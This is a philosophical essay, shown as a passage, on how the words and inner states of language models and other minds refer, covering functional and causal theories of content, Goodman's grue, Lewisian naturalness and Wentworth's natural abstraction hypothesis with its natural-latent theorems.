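Philosophers usually test functional theories on a frog that snaps at passing flies. Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, describes how frogs whose detectors fired at shadows or pellets went hungry, while those whose detectors tracked flies survived and reproduced. But in the frog's usual surroundings, a fly is also food and a small dark thing, so it isn't obvious which of these the detector is about.

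Suppose a frog's ancestors snapped 900 times at flies and 100 times at drifting specks of dirt. All the flies were food, and everything the frogs snapped at was small and dark. If the state that triggers the snap means "fly" or "food", it was right 900 times and wrong 100 times. If it means "small dark thing", it was right every time, and a frog that swallows a pellet today has made no mistake about what it saw. The same record of births and deaths fits all three meanings. Jerry Fodor used this kind of case to argue that natural selection can't determine which meaning is correct, because the same frogs survive however we describe what they ate.

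Fodor is right that counting past cases won't decide whether the frogs represented flies, food or small dark things, but we can also ask what would have happened in different circumstances. If flies had contained no nourishment, catching them would not have helped, so the benefit depended on food. If the food had been large and pale, the frogs would not have snapped at it, so the behaviour depended on its being small and dark. "Fly" is the least supported answer, since a nourishing beetle of the right size would have served just as well.

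Millikan chooses "food", because she looks at what the parts of the frog that use the signal needed to do their job. Karen Neander, who also defends a functional theory, chooses roughly "small dark moving thing", because that is what the frog's visual system can detect. Both descriptions belong in a full explanation of the frog. So function narrows three candidates to two, and which of those we choose depends on whether we are explaining the frog's eye or its survival.

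Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to worry about exactly which content a state has, as long as theories of content help explain behaviour. That is reasonable for a biologist, who can use both descriptions, but less reassuring for someone who wants a machine to water only roses and not everything that looks like a rose.

The frog's history also doesn't involve any particular fly. Evolution gave the detector a function concerning a kind of thing, and only present causal contact determines which fly the frog is snapping at. A gardener can learn to keep track of one rose, and her history of success then does involve that rose, but she could only have learned this through contact with it.

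### Whether text carries reference

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on linguistic form can't learn meaning. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks, sounds or bytes, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns to predict their messages so well that it can take one person's place. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never encountered a stick and can't give a useful answer.

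Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a language model's training text is more than form, because it has a history. They contrast a text message from Luke with a trail of ants in the sand that happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The two look alike, but only Luke's message is about Peano, because only Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A model might read the same sentence Luke read and reproduce it. Its word "Peano" refers to Peano if the model also belongs to that community.

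Mandelkern and Linzen say they have no decisive argument about whether a language model belongs to the speech community. They think the strongest argument against membership is that Luke intends to use the name as other people do, while a model perhaps can't intend anything. They are less worried by the requirement that a speaker draw the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", because language models are best at learning connections between words.

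Their final example is Izzy, who spends his life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen of text. His messages about Peano seem to be about Peano. But Izzy is a person, and one of his messages is "Get me out of here!" The example is good evidence that reference doesn't require perceiving the world, but much weaker evidence about whether it requires a mind.

The disagreement with Bender and Koller is narrower than it looks. Bender and Koller ask whether a model can *learn* the relation between words and the world, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words *stand in* that relation, a difference they acknowledge in a note. A plastic label that says "rose" refers to roses, though no one thinks the label has learned anything. Mandelkern and Linzen also set aside whether the model itself, as opposed to its words, refers.

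Other defenders of language models deny that meaning requires reference. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Piantadosi and Hill hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. Concepts such as *justice* and *quark* have no direct basis in perception for people either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the "stochastic parrot" charge, that models only recombine words without meaning, succeeds only if meaning depends on something outside the speaker. These arguments may show that a model's words have meaning, but they don't help explain what the words refer to, since in the permutation argument the referents change while every relation between words stays the same.

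### The designers' intentions

Kripke's chain requires each speaker to intend to use a name as the previous speaker did. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a model's design can replace this intention. Its builders designed it to use words as they are used in its training texts, and this preserves the names' referents.

Wheeler thinks this misdescribes the training, because the model receives posts only as data on which words tend to follow which, not as sentences about people. Wheeler compares this to counting how often "and" appears in philosophy books, where it makes no difference what Kant meant. So the chain breaks, and any reference has to come from somewhere else.

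Wheeler holds that the designers' intentions fix the referent. A thermostat that displays "70.3 F" states a truth, although it intends nothing, because somebody designed it to state the temperature. Wheeler and his son are both called Samuel and share an e-mail account, where their bank sends automatic messages addressed to "Samuel". Each message refers to one of them, although no one at the bank is thinking of either. Likewise, ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false because its designers succeeded in building it to give true and relevant answers. This reference is *derivative* because it depends on people's purposes.

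The argument against Koch is weaker than it looks. Counting the word "and" in books discards everything the books are about, but training preserves much of it, and Wheeler says that the model "has implicitly internalized a semantics". Wheeler also supports the account of training partly with ChatGPT's answers to questions about itself, which are not independent evidence because they repeat what developers have published about how models work.

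Designers' intentions also do little to fix a referent. Nobody at OpenAI had Peano in mind for each sentence a model writes about him. At the bank, a customer record connects each message to one Samuel, but a model has no such record. Wheeler suggests that a model treats names roughly as Searle did, as clusters of descriptions. But if every text about Peano contained Luke's mistake, the cluster would fit Gödel, and "Peano" would refer to him, a result Kripke showed to be wrong. The designers could intend the model to use names as the community does, but then the community's history fixes the referent. Wheeler concedes part of this when he says that an accidental duplicate of a model, which nobody had trained on human writing, would not state truths.

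Mitchell Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025) calls the causal strategy "needlessly controversial" and proposes an account based on J. L. Austin's theory of what people do with words. Koch has since defended the causal account against Green.

### What training selects

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the functional theory to language models in a paper first posted in 2023 and published in its final version in February 2026. They argue that a model's inner states are about things in the world if the states carry information about those things and training favoured the states for doing so.

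The first condition is fairly easy to meet. People write about what they encounter, so text carries information about the world, and a model learns some of it. Like a model, most people have never been near enriched uranium, and what they think about it comes from other people's reports.

For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the later stages of training. A model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and developers then adjust it using human preferences. In a simplified version, judges see pairs of answers and choose the truer one, and training makes such answers more likely. States survive this training because they help the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. A model that makes things up can still have states with this function, just as a heart that skips a beat still has the function of pumping.

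Grindrod (2024) objected that this later stage is too minor to determine whether a model's outputs have meaning, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether an output is about anything doesn't depend on how impressive it is. Very simple organisms have meaningful inner states, and a complicated system might have none.

They argue more tentatively that predicting text could be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can save space by representing the situation the words describe. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of moves to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that its inner states recorded whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When the researchers changed this record for one square, the predicted moves changed to match.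 This is good evidence that a model can infer something its text never states, but weaker evidence that it can refer to a physical thing, because the games in the main experiments came from a program that picked legal moves at random, without a physical board.

On this theory, two otherwise identical models with different histories could differ in what they refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose randomly chosen numbers happen to match those of a trained one. It would produce the same sentences, but its states would not be about anything until it had some training of its own. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes Ellie Pavlick's proposal to settle the question by studying models' representations. On the functional theory, researchers would also have to study how the models acquired those representations.

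### The replies of 2026

Cojocariu objects that a model's selection history connects it to the world only through human raters. The frog's detector survived because flies fed the frog, whereas a model's states survive because people approved of its sentences. Cojocariu concludes that genuine reference requires an organism's own encounters with the world, which text cannot supply. That conclusion is too strong, because people refer to uranium without encountering it. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article cites a preprint from February 2026.)

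But the point about judges raises the frog's problem again. If judges reward true answers, they also reward answers that they *believe* to be true and answers that sound convincing. These are the same answers as long as the judges are right. If they all wrongly believe that foxgloves are harmless, training favours saying so, and the model's state will have tracked the judges' opinion of foxgloves. The judges are instructed to reward the truth, but relying on those instructions repeats Wheeler's appeal to what the designers intended.

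Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models inherit reference from human language, but thinks a chain from a word to an object explains too little. One chain leads from "Paris" to the city in France and another to the city in Texas, so something has to select the right one in each conversation. Rhee calls what selects it a *referential profile*, a structured set of descriptions, inferences, uses and corrections through which speakers converge on a referent. Training extracts a numerical counterpart of this profile from people's writing, and the context activates it in the model. Rhee claims only that models may have a derivative kind of reference, unlike that of people.

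The profile is useful for choosing between two cities when causal chains lead to both. It can't replace the chains, because Luke's profile of Peano fits Gödel, yet Luke still refers to Peano. It also doesn't seem to settle whether a word applies to a flower or to its undetached parts, since speakers who disagreed about this would use and correct the word in the same way.

### The candidates that remain

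The gardener's name "Ruby" shows how much each theory can exclude. In the last column, we assume that she has learned to look after this rose and that her thought of it has the function of guiding this care.

| Candidate for "Ruby" | Causal history | Function |
|---|---|---|
| The tulip in the next bed | Excluded, as it had no part in the naming | Excluded, as her care did not depend on it |
| An identical rose in a distant garden | Excluded, as she was never in contact with it | Excluded, as she learned from this one |
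| One petal | Excluded if it falls and she keeps using the name | Excluded if her care succeeds without it |
| The flower at a single instant | Excluded by later contact | Excluded, as care takes longer than an instant |
| Linked stages or undetached parts of the flower | Remain | Remain |
| The flower with or without a few surface molecules | Remain | Remain |

Both theories can therefore pick out the tulip and exclude its distant duplicate, which description alone could not do. Function can also explain why an infant's or a gardener's attention settles on a whole body. Treating the flower as one thing affects whether a plan to move or water it succeeds, but counting the last few surface molecules as part of it almost never does. This explains why people don't bother to draw an exact edge, but it doesn't determine where that edge would be.

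Causal and functional theories still depend on a way of dividing the world into kinds. Putnam's account of "water" requires other samples to be the *same liquid* as the one in the glass, and someone has to say which differences between samples matter. The functional theory requires a preferred explanation of past success, but "food" and "small dark thing" both explain it well. Lewis would settle such cases by holding that some candidates are more natural than others, so the right division would depend partly on the world itself.

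The remaining candidates may differ between a model and a person. In a later post on the philosophy site *The Brains Blog*, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that the contents of a model's states are partly or wholly "alien". Training rewards whatever helps with prediction or pleases the judges, so a model's states may divide the world differently from the way people do. A model's state for "rose" might track roses as people write about them, including those in poems and seed catalogues, without distinguishing a flower from its stem.

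## Whether the divisions belong to the world or to the observer

A gardener treats a flower and its stem as two things, while a language model might not distinguish them. If neither has false beliefs about the garden, it isn't obvious that one division is better. Some philosophers think certain divisions are better because of how the world itself is structured. Others think a division can be good only for creatures with particular senses and aims.

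### Green and grue

Someone who has examined a thousand emeralds and found them all green will conclude that all emeralds are green. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* traces this reasoning to the principle that instances of a generalisation confirm it. In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word *grue* to show that this principle is false. Something is grue if it is green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before that date.

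Suppose the date is the start of 2050. Every emerald that anyone has seen so far is grue as well as green, so the thousand emeralds seem to support "all emeralds are grue" just as strongly. But the grue claim implies that any emeralds people first see after that date will be blue.

One objection is that the definition of "grue" mentions a date, while that of "green" doesn't. Goodman's reply uses a partner word, "bleen", which applies to blue things observed before 2050 and to green things not observed by then. A speaker who grew up with these two words would define "green" as "grue if observed before 2050, and otherwise bleen", so their definition of "green" would mention a date. Broadview Press' *Sceptical Doubts and Puzzles* (2011) concludes that the way we talk seems partly to determine what we take our experience to be evidence for.

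Goodman's own solution was that "green" is more *entrenched* than "grue", because people have used it far more often to predict new cases. He thought that this history of use makes a category right. A community that had always used "grue" could therefore defend it in the same way.

We can construct similar examples with individual objects. Let a "rosip" be the rose until Friday and the tulip in the next bed from then on. Wentworth's bit count rules out the rosip, because a boundary that jumps to the tulip leaves the rose's lasting structure outside, and f(X) has to include that structure. This result doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary, since renaming the particles doesn't change how much information they carry. But Wentworth also penalises complicated boundaries, and that penalty may depend on vocabulary, because we need a whole clause to describe the rosip's boundary and another speaker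 might need only a word.

### Natural properties

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) argued that a small minority of properties are *natural*, whatever language we speak. Things that share natural properties resemble one another, and these properties help determine what a thing can cause. Lewis counted any class of actual or merely possible things as a property, so any two things, however different, share infinitely many properties. Because properties in this broad sense "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well", sharing one usually does little to make things alike.

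Naturalness comes in degrees. The most natural properties are the perfectly natural ones, which Lewis expected physics to discover and which may include electric charge. The longer a property's definition in terms of these, the less natural it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* gives an example: being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish. Those who accept this ranking consider it objective in the sense of mind-independent, because they think it would be the same if our interests were different, or even if intelligent life had never existed.

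Theodore Sider pointed out in 1995 that the length of a property's definition may not be a good measure of how natural the property is. Greenness might have no finite definition in terms of fundamental physics. Grueness would then have none either, so the two would be equally natural by that measure. "Flower" is probably no easier to define than "green". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still broadly accept length as a rough guide.

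### Reference magnetism

Lewis used naturalness to answer Putnam's permutation argument. He proposed that some referents are more *eligible* than others because they are more natural, and that among the interpretations that fit people's use of their words equally well, the most natural one is correct. Philosophers call this view *reference magnetism*. In the shifted interpretation of the small garden, "flower" applied to the tulip and the bee but not to the rose. The tulip and the bee have little in common that the rose lacks, so that grouping is a poor candidate for what "flower" means.

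Lewis thought it was possible to refer to unnatural properties, since he had just referred to grueness himself. Reference depends on the balance between naturalness and use. Lewis illustrates this with "quaddition", which Saul Kripke invented for a puzzle about following rules. Quaddition gives the same answers as addition unless any of the numbers is above a certain bound, in which case the answer is always 5. A pupil who has never added numbers that large has done nothing to show which of the two they mean by "plus". Lewis says they mean addition by default, because quaddition is "worse by a disjunction". To mean quaddition, they would have to say or think something that fits addition badly.

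Individual things can also be more or less eligible. Lewis compares a cat named Bruce with a cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter always a few steps behind him. Bruce is far more eligible because the density of matter and the mix of chemical elements change abruptly at his edges, and because he is at the centre of many more causal chains.

The same test helps with Quine's "gavagai" argument. An arbitrary undetached part of a rose has no such edge where it meets the rest of the flower. A momentary stage has an edge in space, but nothing changes abruptly when it begins or ends. The whole, lasting flower is therefore a better candidate than either. If naturalness exists and has this role, this is an advantage over causal history and function, which couldn't exclude these rivals. But the test doesn't give the flower an exact edge, because the million collections of molecules that differ only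 at the surface are about equally well marked off. Nor does it clearly separate the flower from its stem, which is made of much the same sort of material.

Sider's *Writing the Book of the World* (2011) extended naturalness beyond the properties that predicates express. We can also ask whether conjunction ("and") is more natural than disjunction ("or"), or whether "there is" has a most natural meaning. If it does, the world may determine whether the garden contains one flower or a million overlapping ones; otherwise, the answer may depend only on how we choose to count.

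### Who ranks the properties

The off-side rule in football shows that a concept can depend on people even when the truth of judgements using it does not. Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, points out that whether a striker is off-side depends only on where the players are. But people invented the rule and have since changed it. Today the striker must not be closer to the goal than the second-last opponent when the pass is made, while in 1866 it was the third-last. Players in 1866 weren't mistaken about the world. Believers in natural properties think that "electron" and "negative charge" differ from "off-side" because the world itself makes them the right concepts to use.

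Dasgupta doubts this because we can invent a rival ranking. Suppose green has naturalness and grue lacks it. Since any class is a property, there is also a property, "graturalness", that grue has and green lacks. Dasgupta imagines "Gruesters" who prefer gratural concepts. If we tell them it is right to think in natural terms, they can reply that it is "gright" to think in gratural ones, and both claims may be true whatever anyone believes. Only a further fact about which concepts thinkers ought to use could settle which to prefer, and nothing more basic could explain that fact. Dasgupta doesn't believe there are any such facts, and so doesn't believe the world has privileged divisions.

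Experience can't favour "green" over "grue" before 2050, because until then the Gruesters' record of predictions is as good as ours. If emeralds are still green after 2050, anyone who bet on finding blue ones will lose their money, and that would be a good practical reason to prefer "green". But this argument judges concepts by how well they help people predict, which is a different standard from Lewis's ranking.

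It's also unclear why reference should follow the ranking. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, asks why the correct interpretation should be the most natural one and not the second-most natural. Lewis answers that our language plainly has a fairly definite interpretation and that something must explain this. But Schwarz thinks shared expectations about when to say "it's raining" already tie the sentence to the weather, without any appeal to naturalness.

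Schwarz also objects that reference magnetism allows words to have meanings that no speaker knows about. Suppose someone introduces "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. The word might then mean only the members of the administration, because they are a more natural class. Lewis could reply that an explicit definition is strong evidence about use and outweighs the difference in naturalness. This seems right for "poiu", but Lewis doesn't say how much use it takes to outweigh a given amount of naturalness, so the theory gives no clear answer in closer cases.

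Schwarz argues that Lewis never held this theory of language. On this reading, naturalness mainly limits how we interpret people's thoughts, and Lewis defended reference magnetism only as the best reply to the problem as Putnam set it up. Lewis's 1983 paper partly supports Schwarz. Lewis says there that the problem looks different once we start with thought, but he also puts forward eligibility as his own proposal.

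Dorr and Hawthorne report in *Naturalness* that some philosophers have taken up the idea of naturalness enthusiastically, while others regard it as "a grave turn for the worse" in metaphysics. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* tries to rebuild Lewis's accounts of reference and other matters without perfectly natural properties. One response in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* is a "parochial" form of eligibility, and Schwarz likewise thinks Lewis was too quick to reject rankings based on our own language or sense of what is natural. A parochial ranking would explain why "green" means green when we say it. But the Gruesters would have their own parochial ranking, so ours wouldn't show that our division is better.

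### The natural abstraction hypothesis

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, a wide variety of minds will come to share certain summaries of the world that are useful for prediction. This is a claim about which concepts thinkers will use, not which they ought to use. *Convergence of abstractions*, from the Dovetail research group, explains why this matters for AI. People's values are about things such as cats and pain, so an AI system that is to act on those values probably needs precise enough versions of the same concepts. The more the environment determines which concepts a mind forms, the easier it will be for the system to acquire them.

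Wentworth, who proposed the hypothesis, adds that the natural abstractions in a given environment form a discrete set. Any particular agent may use only some of them. Someone could have a concept of the flower together with one centimetre of stem, or two centimetres, or any length in between. If Wentworth is right, different agents might use "flower", "stem" or "plant", but their concepts wouldn't be spread evenly over all the possibilities in between.

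### Pressure and a single particle

In a 2024 exchange, Martín Soto asked Wentworth whether natural abstractions depend on what an agent cares about. People find the pressure of a gas useful because they care about large-scale things. An agent that cared about the exact position of one particle might have no use for the pressure.

Wentworth replied that pressure would still be natural for such an agent. For a gas left alone for a while, pressure, volume and temperature summarise nearly everything about its earlier state that helps predict its later state, and the particle's later position is part of that state. Soto objected that knowing the pressure does not help locate the particle. A huge number of arrangements of the particles have the same pressure, and across those arrangements the particle could be anywhere in the container.

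Wentworth answered that an agent can't freely choose what to track, because this depends on what it can observe. Small errors in measuring the particles grow so quickly that, without extremely precise measurements, nobody can predict the particle's position better than the three quantities allow. Knowing the volume helps a little. If a piston halves the container, anyone who knows this gains one bit of information about where the particle is. But if the agent cares only about a much finer detail of the position, even knowing the volume doesn't help, and the agent has no use for any summary.

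Soto concluded that natural abstractions depend on the observer's senses, because different senses could pick up different information and so require different summaries. They might also depend on goals, if the summary only has to cover what matters to a particular goal rather than everything the agent can detect. Wentworth agreed, which is a substantial concession because it means that pressure isn't privileged for every possible observer. Someone who could measure every particle and calculate every collision might understand pressure but wouldn't need it.

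Wentworth still expected capable agents to come to share abstractions. He compared them to players in a game who learn only late what counts as winning. Until then, it makes sense for them to collect resources, gather information and make general-purpose tools. An agent with these goals benefits from learning many abstractions and being able to pick up new ones as needed. Soto added that such agents can extend their senses, as people did by building thermal cameras to detect infrared light. Two agents that kept doing this could end up with very similar concepts, even if they started with different senses.

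Soto found this expectation reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments for it. We could also define a natural abstraction as a good summary for most observers on average, but we would have to decide which observers to include and how to weight them. If observers differ widely, the average may not describe any of them well.

### The six-by-six pixel game

Alfred Harwood, in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that when minds share concepts, it is almost entirely because the minds are alike. Someone with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", someone who has never encountered a laptop won't have a concept of one, and a tarantula won't understand "Bulgaria" no matter what it is exposed to. Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can explain these cases by differences in senses, surroundings or brainpower. To rule out such explanations, Harwood describes a game in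 which two players differ only in their goals.

The game has a six-by-six grid of pixels, each black or white. A player sees the whole grid, moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the pixel under the cursor. After a million steps, the game gives the player a score and resets the pixels at random. A program with unlimited memory could store a separate instruction for each pixel and would need no concepts. If long programs carry a penalty, the player does better by grouping the pixels.

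One scoring rule gives a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. A short program for this rule would use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". The other gives a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the inner four-by-four square, so a short program would use "rim" and "inner square". The players have the same senses, environment and memory limits, but Harwood expects them to form different concepts.

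The first player's concepts, which sort pixels only into top and bottom, do not help the second player. A board that is perfect under the first rule has 8 black pixels in the inner square and 10 white pixels on the rim, so it scores 18 out of 36 under the second rule, the same as the average random board.

However, the game's environment is unusually simple. Its starting pixels are random and independent, so no part of the grid carries information about any other part. Wentworth's theory concerns summaries of such information, and here there is none to summarise. One commenter said that the halves and the square belong to the scoring rules, not to the environment. The game does show that goals can produce concepts without help from the environment, but it doesn't show how much goals matter in an environment with a lot of structure, such as a garden.

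Harwood also gives the example of the honeybee, which has a particular dance for flowers about 40 metres away. People can learn what the dance means, but only researchers who set out to understand bees did so, and it took them years. Harwood therefore doubts that "convergence" is the right word, since it suggests that minds come to share concepts without trying.

### Wentworth's reply

In the comments on Harwood's post, Wentworth agreed that the agents must interact with mostly the same environment. They don't need similar senses, but the more their senses differ, the more capable they must be before they converge. People had no use for radio waves until they could detect them. Another commenter pointed out that deaf-blind people can master the same concepts as everyone else, and that some follow speech by touch. This is good evidence that people can share concepts without sharing senses,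 although deaf-blind people live among others and can learn from them.

Wentworth denied that agents need similar goals or constraints. Their goals only have to reward general-purpose ability, and the agents have to develop it. An agent with narrower abilities might use only some of the natural abstractions.

Wentworth thinks an agent has to use natural abstractions to reason both correctly and efficiently. It can get correct answers by working directly with the low-level details, but it may need exponentially more computation or data. If it uses a simple concept that doesn't match the world, its predictions will be wrong. The players in the pixel game need only two concepts each for one small task, so their differences aren't evidence against this version of the hypothesis.

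Another commenter suggested putting both players on the same board. To predict what the second player will do, the first has to learn the concepts "rim" and "inner square", so a capable player ends up with both sets of concepts. The players then converge, but only because one player's goals have become part of the other's environment. Similarly, anyone who wants to predict a referee's decisions has to learn the off-side rule, though people invented it and could change it. Minds may therefore converge on a concept that depends entirely on people.

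### What would count against the hypothesis

Wentworth says that a failure to converge across different goals and constraints is "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis, so the hypothesis is testable in principle. But he also says that a fully general and capable agent must be able to use nearly all the natural abstractions. If we judge an agent's capability by which concepts it can use, every agent that fails to converge will count as not capable enough, and no result could refute the hypothesis.

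To avoid this, researchers would have to measure ability separately, for instance by choosing a wide range of tasks before looking at any agent's concepts. If two agents in the same environment did equally well on all the tasks and still used quite different concepts, this would be evidence against Wentworth. Researchers would have to rule out that either agent succeeded by using far more computation, since he accepts that low-level reasoning can be correct. "Using" a concept also has to mean more than being able to learn it, or the researchers who learned the bees' dance would count as having converged with bees.

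Wentworth's claim that concepts are discrete can also be tested on less capable agents. It implies that if we trained many agents on different tasks, their concepts would fall into separate clusters. If their concepts of a flower instead varied smoothly in how much stem they included, that would count against the claim. The test needs a reliable way to measure how similar two concepts are.

Harwood suggests some ways to revise the hypothesis. It could require agents to have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, but the more similar they have to be, the closer it comes to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts. Alex Altair, a researcher who discussed the problem with Harwood, suggested measuring how far goals have to change before concepts change much. Perhaps only very strange goals lead to very different concepts. Altair's suggestion seems the most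 promising because it replaces a yes-or-no claim with a quantity. Another option is to claim that the world has an objective set of abstractions whether or not most agents use them, just as general relativity may be correct even if few creatures ever believe it.

### Statements about the territory

Gordon Worley goes further in *No Causation without Reification*. Reifying something means treating it as a thing. Worley distinguishes the "map", our descriptions, from the "territory", the world itself, and argues that causation exists only in the map, as do cups, atoms and wave functions. The territory just *is*, and anything we say about it is part of a map. Worley accepts that something in the territory makes the concept of causation useful. But if causation itself is only in the map, Lewis can't use causal powers to show that some divisions belong to the world.

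Critics in the comments thought Worley was assuming the conclusion. If every word belongs to the map, they argued, then "causation" does too, but so do "apple" and "justice", so we learn nothing about causation in particular from the argument. They pointed out that "there is no causation in the territory" is itself a statement about the territory. One compared it to saying that "snorphblats" can't be described in words and then adding that they have no liver. Worley replied that the point was about knowledge and required no claim about what the territory is like.

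If so, Worley's conclusion has to be weaker than it first appears. People choose the concepts they use in every description, but it doesn't follow that what they describe isn't there. A cartographer decides to mark rivers and leave out trees, but doesn't decide where the rivers run. One critic wrote that concepts can help us see the world rather than hide it from us. Another said that we supply the divisions but not the material we divide.

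Lewis and Wentworth could accept all of this. They disagree with Worley about whether the world is as uniform as dough. You can cut an orange anywhere, but it separates much more easily between the segments. Similarly, the world could have natural divisions even if an observer always chooses where to divide it.

### Correct translation as objectivity

Halvorson (2022), in *Objective Description in Physics*, agrees that every description is given from some point of view, but doesn't conclude that no description is objective. He rejects the ideal of describing the world as it is in itself, which he finds in Einstein, Sider and the moral philosopher Bernard Williams. The ideal might only require the world to be independent of the person describing it, which places no demand on their description. If it instead requires the description to be independent of them, it's hard to see what that would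 mean.

A mathematical object doesn't describe anything until someone says how it applies to the world. Someone who answers "42" when asked what physical reality is like hasn't described it, and adding that 42 *represents* reality hardly helps. Similarly, a map of Paris describes the city only if we know which way up to hold it. Halvorson argues that the same is true of the four-dimensional models of spacetime that physicists use. They help people relate their own descriptions to one another, but they aren't descriptions from no point of view.

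Sider wants a description that is free of arbitrary choices. If one person says that a book weighs one kilogram and another says about 2.2 pounds, Sider would look for a way to state its mass without units. Halvorson doubts that we always need such a description. For example, a surveyor in Princeton could measure every position from Nassau Hall or from another building, 1879 Hall. Describing Princeton with a geometrical plane that has no marked origin still requires a choice, because someone has to decide which point on the plane stands for Nassau Hall.

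Halvorson proposes that objectivity lies in the rules for translating between descriptions. If a and b are two contexts, such as two places to measure from, and f is a physical change from a to b, there must be a translation

D_f : D_a → D_b

from correct descriptions in a to correct descriptions in b. These translations must also agree with one another. If g takes us on from b to c, then

D_(g after f) = D_g after D_f

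Suppose Ben stands 10 metres east of Ann, and Cara stands 5 metres east of Ben. Ann says that the flower is 18 metres east of her. Translating this to Ben's position means subtracting 10, and translating from Ben's position to Cara's means subtracting another 5, which puts the flower 3 metres east of Cara. Translating directly from Ann to Cara means subtracting 15, which also gives 3 metres.

Halvorson develops this from Niels Bohr's view that an objective description is one that people can communicate unambiguously. It also explains why "The room is cold" usually isn't objective. If Bob knows only that the room feels cold to Ann, he may have no rule for working out how it will feel to him. But if they can specify which facts about each of them make the difference, and a general rule connects those facts with how a room feels, "The room feels cold to Ann" can be objective even though it mentions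 her.

One worry is that some rule connects almost any two descriptions. Halvorson replies that the rule must be uniform, as in special relativity, where the relative motion of two observers enters every translation in the same way. This excludes an arbitrary list of paired sentences, but not "grue", because the definitions of "grue" and "bleen" translate every statement about green and blue things exactly and use the date in the same way each time. We therefore can't use translation to decide which concepts to prefer.

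Finding the translation can also be hard. Ann, Ben and Cara already agree on which flower they are measuring and differ only in where they stand, but the garden code must translate a complete list of molecules into a statement about a flower. Halvorson's standard specifies what a successful translation must do, but doesn't supply a rule for producing one. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems about natural latents are meant to give conditions under which one agent's concepts must be expressible in another's.

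### Which sense of "objective" each side defends

Lewis and Sider defend mind-independent divisions, holding that green would be more natural than grue even if nobody had ever seen an emerald. Dasgupta agrees that a fully objective concept would have to be right independently of us, but doubts that any concept meets this standard. Worley rejects mind-independent divisions more broadly, though not a mind-independent world.

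Wentworth defends convergence. He would expect capable Gruesters to give up "grue" because "green" lets them make correct predictions with less effort. This could be true even if the Gruesters are right that no concept is privileged in Lewis's sense. Soto accepts that capable agents may converge but denies that their concepts are independent of their senses and goals. Harwood expects convergence only among agents that are already similar.

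Halvorson defends translatability, which is compatible with many ways of dividing up the world. A gardener who calls the leaves green and a Gruester who calls them grue can both describe them objectively, as long as each can work out what the other means.

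## When one agent's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's

Two agents who learned about the garden separately can't assume that a translation like Halvorson's exists between their concepts. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, under a certain condition, one agent can be sure that her concept can be expressed in terms of the other's concepts, even if she has no idea what those concepts are.

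### Two agents and two petals

In the paper, Alice and Bob each learn a world-model of the same environment. Their models, Mᴬ and Mᴮ, make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Mᴬ) = P(X₁, X₂ | Mᴮ)

However, the two agents may explain the observables with different latent variables, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. This is what Quine's indeterminacy would look like in a pair of world-models, since no prediction about X₁ and X₂ could show that one model is right and the other wrong.

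Suppose the observables X₁ and X₂ are photographs of two petals from the same rose. Each photograph shows whether the petal is red or white and whether it has dew on it. Both petals have the same colour, C. A is whether the first petal has dew, and B is whether the second does. So X₁ = (C, A) and X₂ = (C, B), where C, A and B are assumed to be independent fair bits.

A latent *mediates* between the observables if they are independent of each other once we know its value:

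P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Suppose Alice's latent is the colour C. Someone who knows that the rose is red learns nothing about the second photograph from the first, because only the dew is still unknown, and the dew on one petal is independent of the dew on the other. This means that C mediates between the two photographs. Wentworth and Lorell require both agents' latents to mediate, because a good world-model should explain everything that the observables have in common.

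A latent is *redundant* if each observable determines it without help from the other:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour is also redundant, since either photograph shows it. A latent that both mediates and is redundant is called a *natural latent*, so Alice's latent is natural.

Bob's latent is the pair (C, A). It also mediates, because it contains everything in the first photograph. But it isn't redundant, because the second photograph doesn't show whether the first petal has dew on it. Bob's latent determines Alice's, since he only has to ignore the dew. Hers doesn't determine his, because the colour leaves one bit of uncertainty about the dew. Her concept therefore translates into his, but not the reverse.

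### Why a mediator determines a redundant latent

By Theorem 1, if Λ mediates between the observables and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′. Intuitively, Λ must contain all the information the two observables share. Λ′ contains only shared information, so Λ must contain everything in Λ′.

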